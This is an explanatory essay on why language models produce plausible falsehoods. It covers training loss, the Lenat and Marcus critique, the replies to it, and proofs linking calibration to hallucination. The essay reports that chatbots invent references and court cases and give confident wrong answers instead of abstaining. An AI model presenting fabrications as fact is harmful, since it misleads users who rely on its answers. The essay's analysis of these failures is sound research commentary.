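# Why language models trained on plausible text state falsehoods: the Lenat and Marcus critique and the replies to it

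## How a language model is trained, and how plausible differs from correct

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It is a neural network, which means it calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer questions, write code and summarise documents fluently, but some of what they write is false. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) attributed this to the training itself, which they said yields outputs that are "plausible, but not necessarily correct". Doug Lenat built Cyc, a system that reasons from hand-written statements and rules. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks.

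### From raw text to a chatbot

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while unusual strings are split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the opening "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%. To produce text, such as a chatbot's answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the text is complete.

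Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Given the request "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible continuation of the text but not a translation.

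Post-training makes the base model more useful, usually in three steps that include instruction tuning and preference alignment. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and it raises the probability of the preferred answer. The preferred answer may be false. In one widely used dataset, the preferred reply to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies"; the rejected reply was "Yes."

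The last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics, and rewards the responses that pass. The score depends directly on correctness, but only to the extent that the program tests for it. Some programs check only the form of the response. One prompt that Jurafsky and Martin quote asks whether the government made up the moon landing, and a response passes if it uses any of three set phrases, "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe".

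### What the loss measures

Pretraining needs a single number to push down. That number is the cross-entropy loss:

L = E[−log p(x)]

Here x is a text from the training corpus, p(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over the corpus. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits the loss into one term per token. Each term is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The term grows as that probability falls, so confident wrong predictions add a lot to the loss. With natural logarithms, the term is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%.

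As is usual in the field, Jurafsky and Martin call the token that came next in the text the "correct" one. The word is harmless in a textbook, but here it means only that the token appeared at that point in the text.

An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a corpus, and that "Canberra" follows 70% of the time and "Sydney" the other 30%. (The capital is Canberra.) Let q be the probability that a model gives to "Canberra", leaving 1 − q for "Sydney". The average loss at this point in the text is

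L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1.389 |
| 100% | infinite |

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the minimum is at q = 0.7. The model that scores best therefore reproduces the proportions in the corpus, including the mistakes. A model that was certain of the right answer would score worse than one that gave each city a probability of 0.5, because the formula would penalize it heavily for every "Sydney" in the corpus. If 70% of the sentences named Sydney instead, the minimum would move to q = 0.3, because the formula depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, not on which city is actually the capital.

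The program that picks the tokens can partly correct this. Developers can set a "temperature" below 1, which makes probable tokens more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the model's 70–30 split becomes roughly 84–16, and as the temperature approaches zero, the output is always "Canberra". But with the same setting, a model trained on the swapped corpus always outputs "Sydney". Lowering the temperature favours the majority answer in the corpus, and whether that answer is correct depends on who wrote the text.

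### Why predicting text also teaches facts

The example deliberately uses a fact that nearly a third of the corpus gets wrong. Most writing about Australia gets the capital right, and where text is mostly accurate, a model has to get the facts right to predict it well. To use Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model cannot assign high probability to the correct word after "The square root of 4 is" without something equivalent to arithmetic, or complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" without having stored the name Virginia Woolf. They add that a model can also learn to associate professors with men from repeated sentences like "The professor said that he". It learns facts and stereotypes through the same process, since both help to predict what people write.

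Language models do well on facts that recur often in their training data. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, all of which appear repeatedly in that data.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat pretraining as lossy compression, comparable to an MP3 file that drops the frequencies most people cannot hear. A model keeps what helps to predict the next stretch of text and discards the rest. The researchers estimated how much information a model's internal states carry about the text still to come, and divided it by how much those states carry about the text already read. Across six families of models with downloadable parameters, models with a ratio closer to the theoretical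 optimum tended to score higher on six benchmarks. This is a correlation, however, and the theory implies only that a model will keep what is useful for prediction. It may discard a true detail that rarely helps with prediction.

Tracking even the truth of a statement, separately from its topic or style, can help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to call the Earth flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can lower its loss on the second. In their idealised model of text, each passage is either wholly accurate or filled with random answers. Knowing which kind it is reduces the loss on the next answer by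 up to one bit, and the reduction is largest when the two kinds are equally common.

Their evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). But these labels mostly record that an article presents an event as not having happened, not that the article makes a false claim. The idea is still reasonable, and it also explains why the 70–30 example overstates the damage, since a real model conditions on everything before the blank. If "Sydney" appears mainly in careless forum posts, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability near 100% after the opening of an encyclopedia article and gives "Sydney" a substantial probability only in forum posts.

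Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor correct solutions when nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes them from wrong ones. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could have written. A model that only copied the proportions in the corpus would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, a mild tendency toward the correct solution. The smaller models showed no such tendency.

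When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared at every size, with shares between 43% and 49%. Models did prefer the correct solution to a different false rule, which corrupted only one step, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In tests on larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, he kept the same possible wrong answers and varied only whether a model could learn which of them the corpus would use for a given problem. When it could, the share of the correct solution fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 below.

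These models are tiny and were trained on artificial text, but the pattern makes sense. Random mistakes are hard to learn because they are hard to predict, but people repeat a popular misconception in much the same form, which makes it easy to predict.

### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A plausible false statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term in this field to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries extended it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking models open questions without supplying a document, output came to be judged against facts about the world instead of a source text.

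Researchers still judge hallucinations by both standards, the prompt and the world. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the world, though some use "extrinsic" more broadly, for anything the source cannot confirm. In an intrinsic example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue forecasts, but the model's summary states that the company exceeded them. A reader needs only the article to catch the mistake. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is also intrinsic. There is one, but in ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. An extrinsic example is the statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

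A factually correct answer can still be marked wrong for being unfaithful to the passage the model was given. For example, a model told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

Some writers object to the word "hallucination" because nothing resembling human perception is involved. One alternative in the literature is "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling gaps in memory with invention. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true.

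A model's confidence can matter as much as whether it is right. A language model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, one who announces a 30% chance every day is calibrated but of little help.

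Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training. But pretraining calibrates predictions about text. If "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" 70% of the time in the corpus, a model that gives it 70% is exactly right about the text and badly underconfident about Australia. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes mistakes, just as a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain will see three in ten of those days stay dry.

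A forecaster can announce the 70%, but a chatbot that states one answer flatly conveys none of the uncertainty. It could instead abstain, or decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or asking for more context, but often it doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

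In *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. It still denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute hallucination to training objectives and the way people score models, not to an inherent defect. They also prove that pretraining creates pressure towards error even when every sentence in the corpus is true. Lenat and Marcus drew the harsher conclusion that trustworthy AI would need a second, quite different kind of system alongside the language model. The main disagreement is over whether training can close the gap between plausible and correct output in a model trained on plausible text.

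## What Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023

Lenat spent the last 40 years of his life on Cyc, trying to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help from symbol manipulation, the kind of rule-governed operation that algebra and ordinary computer programs use. In an obituary of Lenat, Marcus recalls that the two worked for about a year on a manuscript about the lessons of Cyc, which reached nearly 40,000 words but which they never finished. When Lenat realised how little time he had left, he wrote a shorter paper that drew on the manuscript, and Marcus helped to polish it as "a junior partner". The paper came out on July 31, 2023, a month before Lenat died.

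The paper critiques the chatbots of summer 2023, chiefly ChatGPT and Google's Bard. It predates models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Untrustworthy, unstable, brittle

Lenat and Marcus sort the failures of these chatbots under three labels, and they use "untrustworthy" for making things up. When a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, it cited an article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*. The journal is real and the people named as authors had published in it, but the article did not exist. A judge had also just sanctioned lawyers for citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and several people had been accused of crimes, including sexual harassment, based on invented evidence.

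An invented reference is a good example of plausible but false output, because each part is likely and only the combination is false. Invented references are also easy to count. A research letter in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that 98% of the medical articles GPT-3.5 cited were fake, compared with 21% for GPT-4 (summarised in Links Medicus, 2023, *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show low accuracy in citing journal articles*). Fakes were more common on narrow topics than on broad ones. Both models began as next-token predictors, so the training objective alone does not determine how often a model invents a source. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) propose using the accuracy of references to rate a chatbot's general tendency to misinform.

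The evidence for "unstable" is a single study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that accuracy in the first version of the study fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. In a further test with 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The article concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites, so GPT-4 had not lost that ability.

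Chen and colleagues revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was close to chance. The newsletter used different composites, which may explain why it found that the March version was merely guessing. It chose products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and a model can tell from the last digit that those are not prime.

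The two teams also disagree about what the March version was doing when it got an answer right. For 19997, it listed every prime up to the square root, stated that none of them divides the number and concluded, correctly, that it is prime. Chen and colleagues count this as sound reasoning. AI as Normal Technology objects that the model never did the divisions. The objection has merit, because a written primality check usually looks like a list of candidate factors followed by "none of these", whether or not anyone has done the arithmetic. In another reply, the same version wrote that 4323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3, although 4323 is 3 × 1441.

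Much of the drop occurred because the June version skipped its reasoning steps. The researchers told both versions to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in *Scientific American*'s *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was improving or declining. The study matters to anyone who builds on a model because it shows that the company can change the model's behaviour while they are using it. It is weak evidence that training on plausible text makes a model unstable, since OpenAI had altered the model between the two tests.

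Lenat and Marcus call a model "brittle" when it makes mistakes "no person would make". ChatGPT wrote to them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also gave wrong answers when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether a skateboard would run as well on wheels that were not round.

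Single questions like these date quickly, but the general pattern lasts longer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested it in November 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and kept only questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, so much of the remaining problem differs from the text-only mistakes of 2023.

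People also make mistakes on such questions. Those who tried one question from each group, with only pen and paper, got 90.8% right, and Kelly and colleagues attributed every miss to human error. These participants did not have to get 16 answers in a row right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in humans and language models, describes giving people a second chance at simple questions they had got wrong, such as where Chicago is after someone facing it turns right. Their second answers matched their first to a moderate degree, so the errors were not all lapses of attention. By late 2026, the best models' brittleness on easy questions showed more in their failure to answer correctly every time than in any single answer.

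### What the models were missing

Lenat and Marcus attribute the failures to one underlying problem, which is that language models understand too little about how the world works. They divide understanding into knowledge, reasoning and world models, citing Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which called for AI built around "cognitive models". Knowledge includes common sense (nobody can be in two places at once) and rough ideas of how things behave (if it rains, whatever is outside and uncovered gets wet). Reasoning combines such pieces of knowledge. For example, someone who hears that the President is flying into town tomorrow may plan a different route, then change back when the evening news reports that the President is going elsewhere. Lenat and Marcus say little about world models separately, and they put the rain example under knowledge.

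Lenat and Marcus argue that systems trained on trillions of words lack common sense because people seldom write down what everybody knows. A search for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" brings up tens of millions of pages on related questions but, they say, none on that one. This explains the Putin mistake well but not the Romeo mistake, since ChatGPT had already stated the fact it needed, that Romeo kills himself, and failed to draw the consequence.

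Lenat and Marcus also borrow a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described human thought as a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They compare language models to System 1 and describe Cyc as perhaps the most extreme example of System 2 in existence. Marcus repeated the comparison in a later interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, adding that the human mind combines the two.

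The comparison suits a chatbot that answers in one word, but it fits badly with a result in the prime-number study that Lenat and Marcus themselves cite. Asking the March version of GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same model improved without any symbolic program, only by writing out intermediate steps, some of them bogus, before answering. So the difference between fast and deliberate reasoning is not simply the difference between neural networks and symbolic systems.

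### The sixteen desiderata

The paper lists 16 capabilities that any general AI should have before people trust it where errors are costly. They fall into six families:

| Family | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy, abduction (inference to the best explanation) |
| Getting the exact meaning | Quantifiers ("every", "some"), modals ("believes that", "hopes that"), contexts |
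| Weighing and revising | Defeasibility, pro and con arguments |
| Accounting for itself | Explanation, meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning |
| Dealing with people | Theory of mind, explicit ethics |
| Practical requirements | Speed, language and physical skills, broad and deep knowledge |

Many of the items concern meaning that people infer without noticing. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not all have the same mother. A system that cannot tell these apart will draw false conclusions from true sentences. Four other items bear most directly on whether an answer is correct and whether a user can find out.

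The first item on the list is explanation. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get increasingly basic answers, ending in first principles or given facts, and every fact and rule of thumb used should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit that this is more than people usually ask of one another, though it is needed in science and for serious medical decisions. The physician in their example asked for this kind of explanation, but ChatGPT gave him a second piece of plausible text, generated in the same way as the first.

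Deduction includes applying a general rule to a case (countries have borders, so Andorra has borders), arithmetic, and exhaustive search, as when a chess player sees that every move leads to mate. It also includes noticing that two statements contradict and distinguishing "I cannot conclude that P" from "P is false". The Romeo exchange shows a failure of the simplest kind of deduction, since anyone who commits suicide at the end of a play dies in it.

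"Defeasibility" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. Most of what people know is true only by default. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. They argue that a trustworthy system should revise its earlier answers as it learns more, and in critical uses should tell the people it misinformed. A system could therefore satisfy the whole list and still be wrong fairly often. If each of ten steps in an argument independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Lenat and Marcus accept this, and say that even logic can lead to error over a long chain of steps that are each usually true. They want people to be able to inspect the chain and find the bad step.

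Lenat and Marcus call their last requirement meta-knowledge. A system should have a realistic picture of what it knows, what it doesn't, and how good it is at various tasks. It should not offer wild guesses as confidently as well-supported claims. This requirement is close to calibration and abstention. It also depends the least on symbols, because any system whose stated confidence matched its accuracy would meet much of it, however it worked internally.

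### The argument step by step

The paper is an essay and does not lay out a formal argument, but its reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Developers train language models to produce plausible output, not correct output.
2. The two differ, because text contains falsehoods and leaves out what everyone knows.
3. So models trained this way lack much of the knowledge, reasoning and world models that correctness requires.
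4. A general AI needs those things, as the 16 desiderata spell them out, before anyone can trust it where errors are costly.
5. Symbolic systems such as Cyc can supply them, but lack the breadth and fluency of language models.
6. So a trustworthy general AI will need to combine the two.

Premise 1 holds for pretraining and approximately for preference alignment. It no longer holds for all of training, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores correctness to the extent that a program can check it.

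Premise 2 is true, but Lenat and Marcus concede something that weakens the conclusion they can draw from it. Much of the models' output is true, they write, "since the patterns of language reflect the real world". They call language a "cloudy mirror", clouded by metaphor and analogy and, less excusably, by misinformation. If plausible and correct output overlap heavily, then training a model to produce plausible output also trains it, imperfectly, to produce correct output, and how much correctness this yields has to be measured.

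The argument is weakest at premise 3. The objective determines what training rewards, but not what a system has to learn to earn the reward, and predicting text well can take real arithmetic and real facts. Getting from "trained to be plausible" to "lacks reasoning" therefore requires either evidence that the models lack it or an argument that such training cannot instil it. The paper offers evidence, but its examples show only that the chatbots of 2023 failed at certain questions in certain wordings, not that the underlying ability was missing. AI as Normal Technology, in its discussion of the prime numbers, points out that a model may have a capability and not display it in response to a particular prompt.

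Premise 4 is closer to a definition than a finding. In a footnote, Lenat and Marcus observe that calculators and calendar apps lack almost all of the 16 capabilities, yet people know when to trust them. They would reply that a calculator does one thing, and that a general system needs more capabilities because nobody can list in advance what it will face. That is fair, but people also trust experts because of their track records, and trust some results because someone else has checked them. Lenat and Marcus do not explain why a general AI could not earn trust in the same ways.

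On premise 5, Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's engineers have found ways to manage all 16 elements, but they grant that Cyc's knowledge and command of English are often not good enough. Step 6 would follow if these two kinds of system were the only candidates and if neither could acquire the other's strengths, as premise 3 states.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Lenat and Marcus's argument has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, 2023 language models are not reliable enough on their own for uses where mistakes are serious. The invented court cases alone are substantial evidence for this. On the strong reading, no amount of further training could make such models reliable enough, so a separate symbolic reasoner is necessary.

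Lenat and Marcus suggest in their abstract that "any trustworthy general AI will need to hybridize the approaches". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they describe what models struggle with "today" and find "room for improvement" in most of the 16 areas. One of their proposals also counts against the claim that trustworthy AI must be a hybrid. They imagine Cyc generating millions or billions of true-by-default statements on which developers could train future language models, and filtering falsehoods out of the training text. If that worked, training would make the language model more correct, and the model could then run without Cyc.

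The text therefore supports the weak claim. Lenat and Marcus also assert something close to the strong claim, but they don't give the argument needed to prove it. Marcus had been working on such an argument for 25 years.

### Marcus's earlier case

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the neural networks popular at the time could not extend a universal rule to cases outside the range of their training examples. He developed the point in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), whose third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, gives an example. Suppose the training data are four binary numbers, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. Asked what goes with 1111, people say 1111, because they infer the rule "copy the input". But the last digit was 0 in every training example, so 1110 fits the data equally well, and some networks output that. In a network with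 a separate output unit for each digit, the last unit has learned only to output 0, and what the other units have learned about copying does not change that. A program that applies f(x) = x outputs 1111, because it treats familiar and unfamiliar values of x alike.

Marcus and his colleagues found that even seven-month-old infants seem to generalise in this free way. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" or "li ti li". They then heard new syllables, and paid attention for longer when these broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they followed it ("wo fe wo").

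Premise 3 lacks this kind of argument, which concerns what a network can learn and not just what it got wrong. But the argument's conclusion is narrower than "neural networks cannot reason". Marcus wrote that networks which spread a variable over several units can represent such rules but do not have to. Language models are also designed differently from the networks he tested, and they include a mechanism that can carry a word from one part of a text to another. Marcus maintains that the problem persists. He told Hoffmann that neural networks approximate functions, and that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

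By 2022 Marcus's case rested more on the behaviour of large models. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, he argued that larger models were getting steadily better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He cited a Google paper as finding that making models like GPT-3 bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. One of his examples came from tests of GPT-3 that he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The prompt described someone with a bad cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

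The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, that bigger models fix such blunders. He described a cycle in which Marcus finds a failure, a larger model gets it right, and Marcus finds another. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, in the magazine *Noema*, similarly presented symbolic reasoning as the latest supposed barrier, after earlier ones had been overcome. The psychologist Steven Pinker, also a sceptic, admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a massively trained network could do. But he still thought that extrapolating text was a different goal from expressing and perceiving intentions.

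Marcus made both the weak and the strong claim in his answers to Alexander. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he wrote that language models are, on their own, "inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world. He thought that particular examples get fixed but the general problem remains. Yet in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he insisted that the failures were evidence, not proof, and put the probability that AI will need symbol manipulation at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. He said he would change his mind if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films and answer open-ended questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.

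GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, a few months before Marcus's paper with Lenat. A forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that it correctly answered 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Some readers suspected that the problems were in the training data. One reader had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, but others found that it miscounted the words in a sentence. Another reader argued that if some class of problems stays hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test that successive generations keep failing. The Romeo, Putin and skateboard questions were new examples of the old kind, so they could not serve as that test. *Humanity's First Exam* cannot yet serve as one either, because its questions were ones that recent models had already failed, and only testing later models can show whether they stay hard.

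## How learning from true text still produces false statements

Language models state falsehoods partly because some of their training text is false. But in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that even if every sentence in the training text is true, a base model that fits the text well will still generate certain kinds of falsehood, and they derived a lower bound on how often this happens.

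It is hard to prove that learning from true text leads to false statements, because some models never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no mistakes, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But both do badly at the pretraining task, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen.

### From generating text to judging it

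Kalai and colleagues consider a set of plausible strings, which excludes gibberish, and divide it into valid strings, V, and errors, E. Real text follows a distribution p that assigns zero probability to errors. The base model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

They then define a yes-or-no task called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid strings drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to label each one. Nobody trains a base model to do this, but it can serve as a classifier anyway, because it assigns a probability to every string. Kalai and colleagues label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. (This threshold is what each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the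 errors.) If err_iiv is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when errors far outnumber valid strings. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

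The proof covers the two ways the classifier can go wrong. One is to accept an error. Errors make up half the test, and each of the |E| errors is equally likely, so each one the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least twice as much to err.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up 30% of real text. Valid strings are half the test, so this adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. The model must also produce strings from below the threshold about 30% of the time, give or take δ. Few of those can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid strings below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, so the model's error rate is at least 2 × 15% − |V|/|E| − δ.

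A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday did not appear in the training data, and consider only the 365 sentences that give her a birthday. One is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every sentence. It classifies all the errors correctly and every valid item incorrectly, so err_iiv is 50%. No sentence is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

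If the model always names 1 January instead, and that is not her birthday, δ rises to 1 and the bound falls to zero, even though the model is always wrong. If it always answers "I don't know", which counts as valid, δ is again 1 and the model is never wrong. A large δ therefore removes the guarantee of error but does not make a model truthful. The bound does imply that a model that avoids errors on unlearnable questions must be miscalibrated.

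### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

So the argument needs δ to be small after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues justify this by making precise the idea that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Let A be the set of strings above the threshold. Multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes

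L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), which has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. Suppose that 60% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 50% of real text does. Multiplying the probabilities of outputs above the threshold by two-thirds, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, brings the model's share down to 50% and cuts the loss by about 0.02. Training that proceeds by small improvements should find this simple adjustment if the model is flexible enough to make it.

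This is a weak kind of calibration, because it compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would pass. It also concerns loss on new text. A model that has memorised its training sample can have a very low loss on that sample but a large δ on new text.

Evidence suggests that base models meet a more demanding standard. A model can answer a question about France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions.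 Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also attribute the calibration of a model's answers to the cross-entropy loss. A model that was regularly overconfident in its answers could lower its loss by correcting for it. But it can do so only if it can predict, before it begins to write, which answer it is likely to give. It cannot predict this when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written, and they found that step-by-step reasoning did break the calibration. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which no longer minimises cross-entropy, also broke it.

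### Facts with no pattern

When δ is small, the error rate depends on how well the model distinguishes valid strings from errors. A good model learns to reject misspellings that weren't in its training text, because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays don't follow a pattern, so training on a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help the model identify the next person's.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already analysed this case. They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from text that states them. One systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But when the same model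 writes sentences about people's lunches unprompted, nearly all of them are false, because the possible lunches far outnumber the ones people actually ate.

How often a calibrated model states falsehoods depends on how much of the world its corpus leaves out. This can be estimated from the corpus alone, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%, because if one butterfly is removed from the collection at random, the chance that its species is missing from the other 99 is exactly 20%. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass.

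Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to facts that appear once in training, which they call monofacts. They proved that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from terms that are small when the corpus is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. As a hypothetical example, if half of all posts about lunches described a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about. They give reasons to think that monofacts are common even in a corpus the size of the web. Developers remove duplicate documents, public meeting notes are full of details nobody repeats, and in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows.

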